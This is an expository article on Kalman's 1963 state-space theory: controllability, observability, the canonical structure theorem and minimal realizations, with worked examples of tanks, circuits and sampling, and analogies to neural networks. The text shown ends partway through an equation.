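# Kalman's state-space and input-output descriptions of dynamical systems, and what they imply for understanding neural networks

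## Two ways to describe a system that changes over time

A dynamical system is anything whose condition changes over time according to a rule, such as a pendulum, an electrical circuit or a running computer program. Engineers describe such systems in two ways. A state-space description names a set of internal variables, the state, and gives equations for how inputs change the state and how the state produces outputs. An input-output description gives a rule for getting outputs from inputs without mentioning internal variables. Rudolf Kalman's *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) sets out both and proves that for linear systems, roughly those in which effects add up, the input-output relation determines only part of the state-space description.

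Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, raise a similar problem. A chatbot's user sees the text that goes in and comes out, while the company that trained it can also read every number inside. It is not obvious how much we can infer about those numbers from the text, or how well the numbers explain the text. Kalman's work bears on both questions, sometimes through theorems that apply directly and sometimes only by analogy.

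### A system with one state variable

Take a leaking tank. Between one reading and the next, half of the water drains away, and then someone pours in some more. Write t for the number of the reading, u(t) for the litres that someone pours in after it, x(t) for the litres in the tank and y(t) for what the gauge shows:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t)

y(t) = x(t)

Here u is the input, y is the output and x is the state. The upper equation is the transition rule, which gives the next state from the present state and input. The lower equation gives the output. Together they form a state-space description, which is about as small as one can be.

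If the tank starts empty and receives one litre at t = 0 and nothing afterwards, the gauge shows 0 at t = 0, because the water has not yet arrived, and then 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on from t = 1. Engineers call this sequence the impulse response, which is the output of a system initially at rest (here, an empty tank) after one brief unit input. *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory* (De Schutter, 2000) gives the general formula. If the transition rule multiplies the state by A and the input by B, and the output rule multiplies the state by C, then the response k steps after the pulse is C × A^(k−1) × B. For the tank, A is 0.5 and B and C are both 1, so the response is 0.5^(k−1).

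This one experiment is enough to predict every other experiment that starts from an empty tank. The tank is linear: doubling an input doubles its effect, and the effects of two inputs add. It is also time-invariant, meaning that a litre poured at t = 5 has the same consequences as a litre poured at t = 0, five steps later. So any input amounts to a series of pulses of different sizes at different times, and the output is the sum of the matching impulse responses, each scaled and shifted. Suppose someone pours 2 litres at t = 0, nothing at t = 1 and 3 litres at t = 2. At t = 3 the earlier pour contributes 2 × 0.25 and the later one 3 × 1, which makes 3.5. Running the transition rule step by step gives 2, then 1, then 3.5, the same answer. In general, from rest,

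y(t) = 0.5^(t−1) u(0) + 0.5^(t−2) u(1) + … + 0.5 u(t−2) + u(t−1).

This formula, which no longer contains x, is an input-output, or black-box, description. It is complete for a tank that starts empty. In continuous time an integral replaces the sum, and the operation is called convolution in both cases.

The formula fails for a tank that starts with water in it. If the tank holds 8 litres at t = 0 and no one pours in more, the gauge reads 8, 4, 2, 1, but the formula predicts zeros. Adding the term 0.5^t x(0) corrects this, but the formula then depends on the tank's initial state, x(0).

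### The transfer function

Before the 1960s, engineers usually described the input-output relation of a constant linear system (one whose rule does not change over time) with a transfer function rather than a sum of shifted pulses. The transfer function is the Laplace transform of the system's impulse response. The transform multiplies the response by e^(−st) and integrates over all positive times t, which gives a ratio of polynomials in the new variable s.

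A continuous version of the tank, dx/dt = −x + u with output y = x, has the impulse response e^(−t), whose Laplace transform is 1/(s+1). The z-transform does the same job for systems that move in steps. It turns the original tank's impulse response, 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, …, into 1/(z − 0.5).

The transform turns convolution into multiplication. If a system starts at rest, the transform of its output is the transform of its input times the transfer function. When the output of one device drives another, the transfer function of the combined system is the product of the two devices' transfer functions. The roots of a transfer function's denominator, called poles, show how the response decays or grows. The pole at −1 in 1/(s+1) corresponds to the decay e^(−t), while a pole at +1 would give the growth e^t.

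### Control theory around 1960

The approach had long been successful. Raginsky's *The State–Space Revolution in the Study of Complex Systems* traces it to James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on governors, which hold a steam engine at constant speed. Maxwell showed that a governor's stability depends on the roots of a polynomial. In the 1930s and 1940s Hendrik Bode, Harry Nyquist and others built feedback engineering on the same kind of mathematics.

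By the late 1950s, engineers were working on systems that classical methods described poorly. De Schutter recounts that these methods suited systems with one input and one output, while aerospace, chemical process control and econometrics all needed models with several of each. Classical methods also assumed that the rule governing a system stays the same over time, but a rocket's rule changes as it burns fuel and gets lighter. State equations handle both cases with little extra effort because x, u and y can become lists of numbers, A, B and C can become matrices, and the matrices can change with t. Work by Richard Bellman and Kalman revived interest in state equations.

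The result was a field with two vocabularies. Kalman wrote that the key words in the older one were "frequency response" and "pole-zero patterns", and that its main tool was the theory of complex functions. People using the newer one talked about state variables and transition equations and used abstract linear algebra. Both groups claimed to be talking about the same problem, but Kalman thought the literature was confusing on whether they were. He complained that researchers and practising engineers had trouble communicating, and that important results of the older theory had not found their place in the newer one. He blamed an imprecise understanding of what a dynamical system is. Many authors treated a system and its transfer function as the same thing, and he listed the errors that followed.

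The dispute over methods did not last. De Schutter notes that in the early 1970s Vasile Popov and Howard Rosenbrock extended much of the transfer-function approach to systems with several inputs and outputs. Engineers now convert between the two descriptions as needed, but a transfer function still applies only to a system that starts at rest.

### What counts as a state

Kalman wanted a definition of "system" that did not depend on either description, and he took it from Newtonian mechanics. The present positions and momenta of a set of particles, and the forces that act on them from now on, determine how the particles will move. It makes no difference how the particles reached their present state, and future forces have no effect on the present. Kalman turned these properties into five axioms, which in plain words are as follows.

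1. There is a set of possible states and a set of times.
2. There is a set of admissible inputs, each of them a function of time.
3. There is a transition function. Given a starting time, the state at that time and the input from then on, it yields the state at every later time. If no time passes, the state does not change. Stopping midway and restarting from the state reached gives the same result as running straight through. And two inputs that agree up to some moment lead to the same state at that moment, however much they differ afterwards.
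4. Every output is a function of the time and the present state. (In a footnote Kalman allowed outputs to depend on the present input as well.)
5. The transition function and the outputs are continuous, so that small enough changes in the state or the input have small effects.

The condition about stopping and restarting is the most important. It means that once the present state is known, the history that led to it adds nothing to a prediction. For example, if we pour 8 litres into an empty tank and read the gauge one step later, or pour in 16 litres and read it two steps later, the tank holds 8 litres either way. No later experiment on the tank can reveal which of the two happened.

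A pendulum's angle and angular velocity together are a state. The angle alone is not, because a pendulum swinging left through the vertical has a different future from one swinging right through it.

A less obvious case is a device whose output is the rate of change of its input. Textbooks of the time called it a system, but Kalman objected that it is not one in the sense his paper needed. To satisfy the axioms, its state would have to contain the past input as a function of time, and no finite list of numbers can represent an arbitrary function. The whole input history can always serve as the state, but the useful cases are those in which a few numbers can replace it, as one number does for the tank.

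Kalman informally described the state as the *minimum* information about the past that suffices for prediction, but his axioms do not require a minimum. If someone added a second variable to the tank's equations that tracked the total litres poured in but never affected the gauge, the enlarged system would still satisfy every axiom. His theorem applies to systems like this, whose state contains more than prediction needs.

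### Why Kalman started from the state

One could instead define a system by its inputs and outputs, which can be observed and have a concrete physical meaning. Kalman himself insisted that the state is an abstract quantity that nobody can measure directly, and its numerical values depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. He reported that much of the literature defined systems by their inputs and outputs, using the convolution formula as the definition.

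His main complaint was that such a definition does not explain what to do with a system that is not at rest. He also pointed out that the state equations describe something an engineer can build. On the analog computers of the period, which solved differential equations with electrical circuits, the matrices of the state-space description amounted to a wiring diagram. Calculating the impulse response from the state equations is routine, as it was for the tank, but finding the state equations from the impulse response is harder because very many different systems may share one response. Kalman called each of these systems a realization of the response, and asked which one is the actual system.

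The objection about systems not at rest is hard to answer, but Kalman's appeal to physics is weaker. He justified the axioms by the success of classical mechanics, which is a good reason to expect that machines and circuits have a state of manageable size but does not prove that everything with inputs and outputs has one.

### Black boxes

The phrase "black box" also comes from engineering. During the Second World War, workers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar, housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled enclosures. Cybernetics, the postwar study of control and communication in machines and animals, then adopted the idea, which electronic engineers had already described. In *Building the Black Box*, Petrick (2020) traces how it spread from cybernetics to models of the human brain.

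In a preface added to *Cybernetics* (1948) in 1961, Wiener defined a black box as a device that performs a definite operation on the present and past of its input, but whose internal structure we may not know. A white box is one that somebody has built to a plan so that it has an input-output relation chosen in advance. Wiener also described how to copy a black box using white boxes. The method feeds the same random noise into the black box and a collection of white boxes, multiplies the black box's output by each white box's output, and averages the products over time. These averages determine how much of each white box to include in the copy. Wiener wrote that the copy does the same job as the original "even though its internal structure may be vastly different".

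*Building the Observer into the System* (Fields, 2014) uses a stricter definition of a black box, in which observers have access only to the exterior and may guess at the box's workings but cannot take it apart. A neural network on its owner's computer is not a black box in this sense, since the owner can inspect all of it. An input-output description of that network is still a black-box description, because it leaves out the interior whether or not anyone could inspect it.

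### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units. A typical unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. The unit's value for a given network input is called its activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the incoming numbers for the next.

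The nonlinear step means we can no longer find the output by adding up the responses to separate pulses. Take a unit with weights 2 and −1. The inputs (3, 1) give 5, and the inputs (1, 4) give −2, which the unit replaces with 0. The combined inputs (4, 5) give 3, whereas adding the two separate outputs gives 5 + 0 = 5.

Developers use a program to set the network's weights, in a process called training. The program starts with random values, measures the network's error on a batch of examples, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats the measurement and adjustment many times. When training ends, the developers usually freeze the weights.

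Some networks work through a sequence one item at a time. In a recurrent network the activations computed at one step return as part of the input to the next:

x(k) = f(W x(k−1) + V u(k))

where W and V are tables of weights and f is the nonlinear function. Take away f and this is the form of the tank's transition rule.

A language model is a network that predicts text. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. Most current language models are transformers. Instead of a recurrent loop, they use attention, an operation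 that combines values from earlier positions, weighting each by its relevance to the current one.

### Three readings of a network as a dynamical system

"Time" can mean several things in a neural network, and the state changes with the choice.

| Time | State | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer depth | All activations at one layer | None after the start; the text or image sets the initial state | Logits after the last layer |
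| Position in a text | Whatever the network carries forward from the tokens so far | The next token | Logits for the token after it |
| Training step | The weights, plus any running totals the training program keeps | A batch of examples | Any measurement of the network, such as its error on a test |

If we treat a neural network's depth as time, each layer is one step, and the transition rule changes from step to step because each layer has its own weights. The activations at one layer are enough to determine the later ones, unless a connection skips that layer, in which case the state must also include what the connection carries. The network receives its input only at the start, so an impulse response, which describes how a system at rest responds to a later input, has no natural counterpart here.

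Position in a text comes closest to what Kalman had in mind, since inputs keep arriving and outputs keep leaving. Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Selective State Space Models*, who build networks from modified linear state equations, spell out the correspondence: the input u(k) is the k-th token, the state x(k) holds the relevant information about the tokens up to and including that one, and the model uses the output y(k) to predict token k+1. Given the present state, past inputs are irrelevant to future outputs, which they call the separation property. It is the screening-off condition under another name. In their own design the state also governs how strongly the network takes in each new token. They argue for this with the number 111.11, in which every digit is the same token but has a different value according to its place, so that a rule which looked only at the current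 token would treat all the digits alike. (Their timing differs slightly from the tank's, because token k enters the state at once. With that convention the tank's response to a pulse would begin 1, 0.5, 0.25, with no zero in front.)

The size of the state depends on the network's design. A recurrent network carries forward a fixed-length list of numbers. A transformer carries forward values for every earlier token at every layer, so its state grows with the text, up to the longest text the model accepts. The tokens themselves could also serve as the state, just as the past input can for Kalman's rate-of-change device, but they would be equally unhelpful for understanding what the network has extracted from them.

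When the clock counts training steps, the weights are part of the state, rather than fixed constants in the transition rule as they are under the other two readings. They are often not the whole state, because many training programs also keep a running total of recent adjustments, called momentum, with a rule such as v(t+1) = 0.9v(t) + g(t), where g(t) is the adjustment computed from the latest batch. This is the same kind of rule as the leaking tank's, with a smaller leak. Two training runs with identical weights but different momentum will have different weights one step later, even on the same batch, so predicting the rest of training requires knowing both.

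None of the axioms requires a system to be linear, and Kalman allowed time to run in steps, so a network can count as a dynamical system in his sense under all three readings. But the proof of his theorem about inputs and outputs depends on linearity. In 1963 he wrote, "Nothing is known about nonlinear problems in this context."

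## What inputs and outputs reveal about a linear system

How much a linear system's input-output relation reveals about its state depends on which parts of the state the inputs can change and which parts affect the outputs. Kalman named these properties controllability and observability a few years before the 1963 paper. Engineers first used them mainly in optimal control, for problems such as steering a system to a target as quickly as possible.

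### Controllability

*Linear State Space Systems & Realization Theory* (Willems, 2008) defines a system as controllable if, for any two states, some input takes it from one to the other in a finite time. Kalman's 1963 definition instead uses changes of coordinates, which replace the state variables with the same number of weighted sums of them, chosen so that the originals can be recovered. A system is completely controllable if no change of coordinates splits the variables into two groups such that neither the inputs nor the first group affects the second. For constant linear systems, the two definitions agree.

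The choice of coordinates matters because checking the state variables one at a time can give the wrong answer about what the input can control. For example, suppose two identical leaking tanks each keep half their water from one step to the next, and a hose adds u litres to each. The hose can bring either tank to any level. But the difference between the two levels halves at every step, however much water the hose delivers, so tanks that start empty always have equal levels. *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems* (Gilbert, 1963) gives the same example in continuous time.

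There is a simple test. Start from rest and apply the transition rule x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) repeatedly. After n steps,

x(n) = B u(n−1) + AB u(n−2) + … + A^(n−1)B u(0).

The states that inputs can produce in n steps are therefore the weighted sums of the columns of the controllability matrix,

[B, AB, A²B, …, A^(n−1)B],

where n is the number of state variables. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Here it counts the independent directions in which inputs can move the state, and the system is controllable if the count is n. Waiting longer than n steps does not help. As Willems shows, each further block of columns either adds at least one direction or adds none, and after a block that adds none, no later block adds any.

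For the identical tanks, B is (1, 1) and AB is (0.5, 0.5), so the rank is 1. If the second tank keeps 0.8 of its water instead, AB becomes (0.5, 0.8) and the rank is 2. An input of −10/3 litres followed by 8/3 litres then leaves 1 litre in the first tank and none in the second. (Negative amounts make sense if x measures litres above or below some normal level.) The rank shows whether inputs can produce every state, but not how large those inputs must be. With factors of 0.5 and 0.51 the rank is still 2, but the same task requires −100 litres followed by 51.

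Some texts use "reachable" where others use "controllable". Kalman's *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968) uses both words, calling a state reachable if inputs can produce it from rest and controllable if inputs can bring it to zero. For constant systems in continuous time, the reachable and controllable states are the same. In discrete time they can differ. For example, if a tank drains completely between readings and has no inlet, a full tank is controllable because it empties itself, but not reachable because no input can fill it. The rank test above is a test of reachability.

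### Observability

A system is observable if a record of its inputs and outputs, together with its equations, determines its state. In Kalman's 1963 definition, which again uses coordinates, a system is observable if no change of coordinates can split its variables into two groups where the second affects neither the outputs nor the first group.

Since the system is linear, an observer who knows the inputs can calculate their contribution to the outputs and subtract it. This leaves the outputs the system would produce with no input, which are Cx(0), CAx(0), CA²x(0) and so on. Stacking C, CA, …, CA^(n−1) gives the observability matrix. Its rank is the number of independent weighted sums of the initial state variables that an observer can work out from the outputs. If the rank is n, the observer can solve for the whole state. If it is less, some nonzero state gives an output of zero forever,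 and adding that state to any other leaves the outputs unchanged. In continuous time, successive derivatives of the output take the place of successive readings, as *Observability and Controllability of Nonlinear Networks* shows.

Transposing each matrix, so that its rows become columns, and swapping the roles of B and C turns the controllability test into the observability test, and vice versa. A theorem about controllability therefore usually has a counterpart about observability.

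### Four tanks

Suppose four leaking tanks, with no pipes between them, keep 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 of their water from one step to the next. A hose delivers u litres each to tanks 1 and 2. A single gauge shows the combined contents of tanks 1 and 3.

x1(t+1) = 0.5x1(t) + u(t)

x2(t+1) = 0.8x2(t) + u(t)

x3(t+1) = 0.3x3(t)

x4(t+1) = 0.9x4(t)

y(t) = x1(t) + x3(t)

The columns of the controllability matrix are (1, 1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.8, 0, 0), (0.25, 0.64, 0, 0) and (0.125, 0.512, 0, 0). The first two are independent, and the others are weighted sums of them, so the rank is 2. The rows of the observability matrix are (1, 0, 1, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.3, 0), (0.25, 0, 0.09, 0) and (0.125, 0, 0.027, 0), so its rank is also 2. For example, if the hose is off and the gauge reads 10 and then 3.8, tank 1 must have started with 4 litres and tank 3 with 6. The readings give no information about tanks 2 and 4.

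So tank 1 is controllable and observable, tank 2 is controllable but not observable, tank 3 is observable but not controllable, and tank 4 is neither.

The impulse response k steps after the pulse, CA^(k−1)B, is a sum with one term for each tank. Each term is the tank's entry in C, times its decay factor to the power k−1, times its entry in B. Tank 2 has a zero in C, tank 3 has a zero in B and tank 4 has both, so the sum is just tank 1's term, 0.5^(k−1). This is also the impulse response of a single tank with decay factor 0.5, so if the system starts at rest, no experiment with the hose and the gauge can distinguish the four tanks from that one. Changing the other three decay factors, or adding forty more tanks like tank 4, would not change the impulse response.

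### The same system in other coordinates

The example is easy because each variable belongs entirely to one part. Now describe the same tanks with four new variables:

z1 = (x1 + x2 + x3 + x4)/2

z2 = (x1 − x2 + x3 − x4)/2

z3 = (x1 + x2 − x3 − x4)/2

z4 = (x1 − x2 − x3 + x4)/2

The equations become

z1(t+1) = 0.625z1(t) − 0.225z2(t) + 0.025z3(t) + 0.075z4(t) + u(t)

z2(t+1) = −0.225z1(t) + 0.625z2(t) + 0.075z3(t) + 0.025z4(t)

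z3(t+1) = 0.025z1(t) + 0.075z2(t) + 0.625z3(t) − 0.225z4(t) + u(t)

z4(t+1) = 0.075z1(t) + 0.025z2(t) − 0.225z3(t) + 0.625z4(t)

y(t) = z1(t) + z2(t)

Both ranks are still 2, but someone who had only these equations would have no obvious reason to think that anything was hidden. Every variable now influences every other, a pulse reaches all four within two steps, and all four seem to contribute to the output eventually. From rest, however, inputs can produce only states in which z1 = z3 and z2 = z4, and the outputs reveal only the sums z1 + z2 and z3 + z4. The only quantity that is both controllable and observable is (z1 + z2 + z3 + z4)/2, which is the water in tank 1.

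Kalman illustrated the point with a four-variable system in which fifteen of the sixteen entries in the matrix corresponding to A were nonzero. A change of coordinates separated the system into four parts of one variable each. A second change of coordinates gave different numbers but again put one variable in each part.

### The canonical structure theorem

Theorem 5 of the 1963 paper, the canonical structure theorem, generalises this. For any linear system with finitely many state variables, at any given moment, there are coordinates in which each variable belongs to one of four parts. Many choices of coordinates work, but the number of variables in each part is the same for all of them. The theorem also restricts which parts can influence which others.

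| Part of the state | In the example | What can influence it | What it can influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controllable and observable | Tank 1 | Inputs; the observable but uncontrollable part | Outputs; the controllable but unobservable part |
| Controllable but unobservable | Tank 2 | Inputs and all other parts | Nothing else |
| Observable but uncontrollable | Tank 3 | Nothing else | Outputs and all other parts |
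| Neither | Tank 4 | The observable but uncontrollable part | The controllable but unobservable part |

The restrictions follow from the definitions of "controllable" and "observable". An unobservable variable can't influence an observable one, because it would then affect the outputs, and a controllable variable can't influence an uncontrollable one, because inputs could then drive the uncontrollable one. The theorem permits the other links but doesn't require them, and the tanks have none.

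Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, show how to find such coordinates for a constant system. They start with the reachable states, which inputs can produce from rest, and the unobservable states, which give no output when there is no input. Each set is a subspace, meaning that adding or scaling its members always gives another member. Axes that span the overlap of the two sets give the controllable but unobservable part. The extra axes needed to span all the reachable states give the controllable and observable part, and those needed to span all the unobservable states give the part that is neither. Any further axes needed to span the full state space give the observable but uncontrollable part. The transition rule never takes a state out of either set, which rules out the forbidden links.

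Willems points out that the system determines the two starting sets and their overlap, but many different choices of extra axes would complete them equally well. So it is slightly wrong to treat the uncontrollable part as a definite region of the state space. Kalman warned in the 1968 lectures that the unreachable states do not form a subspace. With the four tanks, inputs cannot produce (5, 0, 1, 0) or (2, 0, 1, 0) from rest, because tank 3 holds water in both, but they can produce the difference, (3, 0, 0, 0).

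Elmer Gilbert, of the University of Michigan, deserves part of the credit for the theorem. He and Kalman presented their papers at the same symposium in November 1962. Kalman wrote that Gilbert's work predated his own and that its results "were instrumental in establishing the canonical structure theorem". Gilbert credited Kalman with the concepts of controllability and observability.

Gilbert's version assumes that the system's characteristic roots, which for the tanks are the decay factors, are all different. In suitable coordinates, each variable then evolves independently, as the four tanks do, and one can sort the variables by looking for zeros in B and C. He defended this assumption by arguing that all but a few practical systems can be approximated satisfactorily by one with distinct roots. Without the assumption, the method can fail. Neither of the two identical tanks has a zero in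 B, but the difference between them is uncontrollable.

### From the impulse response to the system

Kalman's main result, Theorem 8, states how much of a system its impulse response determines. Theorem 7 supplies the three steps of the argument.

The impulse response depends only on the controllable and observable part. At rest, all the state variables are zero. A pulse cannot reach either of the uncontrollable parts, so they stay at zero. It can change the controllable but unobservable part, but that part affects neither the outputs nor the other parts. The whole response therefore passes through the controllable and observable part. In discrete time it is C × A^(k−1) × B, where A, B and C are the matrices of that part rather than of the full system.

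The controllable and observable part is a minimal realization, meaning that no system with fewer state variables has the same impulse response. A realization containing any of the other three parts is not minimal, since deleting them leaves the response unchanged. Texas A&M University's *Structure of LTI Systems IV* deletes them in two rounds, first removing the uncontrollable variables and then any unobservable ones among those that remain. For the tanks, the first round removes tanks 3 and 4 and the second removes tank 2.

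A controllable and observable linear system has the fewest variables of any linear system with the same impulse response. *Minimal Realizations* (Frazzoli, 2011) gives a short proof for discrete time, which uses the product of the observability matrix and the controllability matrix, in that order. With one input and one output, the entry in row i and column j of the product is CA^(i+j−2)B, which is a value of the impulse response, so any two systems with the same impulse response give the same product. If a system with n variables is controllable and observable, the product has rank n. A system with m variables, where m is less than n, would give the same product as a matrix with m columns times a matrix with m rows, so its rank could not exceed m. For the four tanks, the top row of the product is 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, and each row is half the one above. The product has rank 1, so the minimum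 is one variable.

Kalman also tried the procedure on a larger case with four inputs and three outputs. A straightforward construction needed eleven state variables. Removing the uncontrollable ones left nine, the same number Gilbert's method gave directly. The two nine-variable systems had different matrices, but their impulse responses agreed to at least four significant digits.

The third step is that all minimal realizations of a response differ only by a change of coordinates. Dahleh and colleagues prove this for constant systems by matrix algebra, but the reason is easier to see if we apply the same input to two minimal realizations, both starting from rest, and pair the states they reach.

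- Every state gets a partner, because both systems are controllable.
- No state gets two. If two inputs lead to the same state in one system, the outputs that follow will be the same for both inputs. The other system has the same impulse response, so its outputs will match too, and since it is observable, the two inputs must have led it to a single state.
- The pairing respects addition and scaling, because both systems are linear, so an invertible matrix describes it.

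If the water in the single tank is measured in millilitres rather than litres, B becomes 1,000 and C becomes 0.001, but A remains 0.5. With a single state variable, the impulse response determines A and the product of B and C, but not B or C separately. With more than one state variable, a change of coordinates can also change the entries of A, but not its characteristic roots.

Theorem 8 states that the impulse response identifies only the controllable and observable part of the system that generated it, and that it does so uniquely up to a change of coordinates. No realization of the response has a smaller dimension than this part. Kalman remarked that Edward Moore's 1956 theorem about finite machines dealt with the same abstract facts.

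The 1963 paper did not include complete proofs, as Kalman acknowledged in his 1968 lectures. For the proof of uniqueness, it cited a manuscript that had not yet appeared. Kalman credited Gilbert with the first proof for constant systems, in the case of distinct roots.

Uniqueness also guarantees less for systems whose equations vary with time, because the change of coordinates can vary too. For example, if x decays like e^(−t), then z = e^(2t)x grows like e^t, but adjusting B and C to compensate keeps the impulse response the same. Kalman noted that one impulse response can therefore have both a stable and an unstable realization. This problem does not arise for constant systems, because a fixed matrix relates any two constant minimal realizations.

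### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the system starts from rest, with its uncontrollable parts at zero. Any water in tank 3 at the start would affect the gauge reading, and the impulse response would not account for it. As Dahleh and colleagues note, outputs from an arbitrary starting state depend on the whole observable part, controllable or not. These outputs still contain no information about tanks 2 and 4.

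Kalman's results depend on finite dimension, which he said he used "in an essential way". With n state variables, the matrix A^n is a weighted sum of lower powers of A (the Cayley–Hamilton theorem), so the rank tests can stop at A^(n−1). The proof of minimality also compares two finite numbers of state variables. Because the results require finite dimension, they do not cover the device whose output is the rate of change of its input.

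Almost every step relies on linearity. Linearity ensures that the reachable states and the unobservable states each form a subspace, with a dimension and axes, and it lets an observer subtract the effect of a known input. A device that stores a fixed number x and outputs x times its input u is not linear in the state and input together. Its output is zero for every x while the input is zero, but an input of 1 makes the output equal x. Whether an observer can distinguish two states of this device therefore depends on the input, and a test that sets the input to zero would wrongly find them indistinguishable.

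### A circuit that behaves like a resistor

Kalman's Example 1 is an electrical network with no controllable and observable part at all. Its equations describe two branches connected side by side across a voltage source. One contains an inductor, the other a capacitor, and each has a resistance of 1 ohm. The state variables are the magnetic flux in the inductor, x1, and the charge on the capacitor, x2. The input u is the source voltage and the output y is the current into the network. With inductance L and capacitance C (here a number, not the output matrix),

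dx1/dt = −x1/L + u

dx2/dt = −x2/C + u

y = x1/L − x2/C + u.

The voltage drives both variables, and both appear in the equation for the current. But the network is built so that L and C are numerically equal. (They may vary with time as long as they stay equal.) The two branches then respond to the voltage at the same rate, like the two identical tanks. Kalman took half the sum and half the difference of the variables as new coordinates, p = (x1 + x2)/2 and q = (x1 − x2)/2, which gives

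dp/dt = −p/L + u

dq/dt = −q/L

y = 2q/L + u.

Of the two state variables, the voltage drives only p, and only q affects the current. If the network starts at rest, q stays at zero and y = u, so the network is indistinguishable from a 1-ohm resistor, and its minimal realization has no state variables.

Suppose L and C are both 1 and someone applies a steady 1 volt to the circuit at rest. The current through the inductor grows as 1 − e^(−t), while the current into the capacitor falls as e^(−t). The two currents add to 1 ampere, even though the flux and the charge are both changing. If instead the flux and the charge both start at 1 and the voltage is zero, current circulates between the branches until it dies away, and none of it appears at the terminals.

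An exact match like this is exceptional. If L and C differ at all, both ranks become 2 and the network is fully controllable and observable. Kalman recalled in the 1968 lectures that he had tried in 1957 to show that controllability is almost always complete, and said that this is true after a small technical correction. But engineers match L and C on purpose in this network. A slight mismatch also makes less practical difference than one might expect from the ranks. If the capacitance is 1% too low, the current stays within 0.4% of 1 ampere after someone applies 1 volt, so someone using an ammeter accurate to 1% could not tell the network from a resistor.

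## How a correct input-output description can mislead

The hidden currents in Kalman's circuit die away on their own, so treating the circuit as a resistor does little harm. Other systems have hidden parts that grow. Kalman described such a system in Example 8, near the end of the 1963 paper, where he collected errors from the engineering literature.

### A growing mode that cancels

The system has three state variables, one input and one output:

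dx1/dt = x2

dx2/dt = 5x1 + 2x3

dx3/dt = −2x1 − 2x3 + 0.5u

y = x2 − 2x1

For a system that starts at rest, the Laplace transform turns d/dt into multiplication by s. With capital letters for the transforms, the first equation gives X2 = sX1, and the second then gives X3 = (s² − 5)X1/2. Putting both into the third equation and collecting terms gives

(s³ + 2s² − 5s − 6)X1 = U.

The output is Y = X2 − 2X1 = (s − 2)X1, so the transfer function is

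Y/U = (s − 2)/(s³ + 2s² − 5s − 6) = (s − 2)/((s + 1)(s − 2)(s + 3)) = 1/((s + 1)(s + 3)).

Each root of the cubic corresponds to a mode, a pattern in which all the state variables grow or decay together at one rate. The roots −1, 2 and −3 give e^(−t), e^(2t) and e^(−3t). Cancelling the factor s − 2 removes the only mode that grows. After a brief unit pulse,

x1 = e^(2t)/15 − e^(−t)/6 + e^(−3t)/10

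y = (e^(−t) − e^(−3t))/2.

At t = 5, x1 is about 1,468 and y is about 0.003. In the growing mode, x2 is always twice x1, so x2 − 2x1 is zero however large they become. The rank tests confirm that this mode is controllable but unobservable, since the controllability matrix has rank 3 and the observability matrix has rank 2.

The transfer function still describes exactly how y depends on u when the system starts from rest. Kalman criticised how engineers used it. They derived differential equations from physics, replaced them with transfer functions, cancelled common factors in the algebra, and then converted the result back into state equations for a computer simulation. In this example, the simulation would have two state variables, both of which settle down, while the real system's state grew without bound. Some elementary design methods introduced cancellations on purpose, and Kalman objected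 that they only disconnect the unwanted behaviour from the output without bringing it under control.

He also warned about factors that nearly match. Suppose the output is really x2 − 1.99x1, so that the numerator is s − 1.99. One second after the pulse, the output differs from the original by 3%. By t = 3 it is about twelve times as large, and it keeps growing.

### Too many integrators

An analog computer needs one integrator, a circuit that adds up its input over time, for each state variable. Kalman concluded from his main theorem that the machine simulates an impulse response correctly only if it uses the minimum number of integrators. His conclusion is a little too strong, because a redundant part that dies away does not harm the output if it starts at zero. But his Example 7 describes a redundant part that is unobservable and unstable. Electrical noise disturbs it, and the disturbance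 grows until the machine leaves the range in which its circuits are linear.

Example 8 is a system of this kind. Suppose its integrators cannot go beyond ±100. After a unit pulse, x2 reaches 100 at about t = 3.3, when the transfer function predicts an output below 0.02. Then x2 stays at 100 while x1 continues to rise, so the two no longer cancel, and a tenth of a second later the output is about −20. Even with zero input, a disturbance of 0.001 in x1 is enough to bring x2 to its limit by about t = 5.7.

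All three variables take part in the growing mode, so an operator could not fix the machine by unplugging a spare integrator. Usually only a change of coordinates separates the redundant part from the rest. The redundant part's behavior also depends on how the engineer derived the equations, so it cannot be predicted from the impulse response. Kalman knew of no book or paper that explained this, though he thought people who worked with analog computers understood it intuitively.

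### An unlucky sampling rate

A digital computer reads a system's output at regular intervals and typically holds the input constant in between. This can hide part of the state that continuous measurement would reveal.

A weight on a frictionless spring completes one full oscillation every 2 seconds, and a computer reads its position every second. If the weight is passing through its resting point at the first reading, it will be back there at every later one, so the readings are all zero whatever its speed. The computer can't control the speed at those moments either. If the weight starts at rest, a constant push lasting one second moves it to a new position but leaves it momentarily still. So the speed at the reading times is neither controllable nor observable, although a continuous record of position would determine it.

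In general, sampling every T seconds can cause this problem when two characteristic roots have equal real parts and their imaginary parts differ by a whole multiple of 2π/T. A single undamped oscillation meets this condition when T is a whole number of half-periods. Factors then cancel in the z-transform, just as s − 2 did in the Laplace transform. R. H. Barker drew attention to a related effect in 1952 under the name "hidden oscillation", but Kalman thought the textbooks dismissed it without real insight.

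At a sampling rate slightly away from the bad one, the system passes the rank tests, but the speed estimate is still very sensitive to measurement error. With a reading every 0.99 seconds, the speed is observable, but each metre per second of speed changes the next reading by only about 0.01 metres. An error of one millimetre in that reading therefore changes the estimated speed by 10 centimetres per second. Kalman noted that small numerical errors near such a rate can greatly distort the system's estimated equations.

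### When the system does not start from rest

In Example 8 the input drives the growing mode, but the output does not reveal it. Transposing the matrices and swapping the roles of B and C reverses this:

dx1/dt = 5x2 − 2x3 − 2u

dx2/dt = x1 + u

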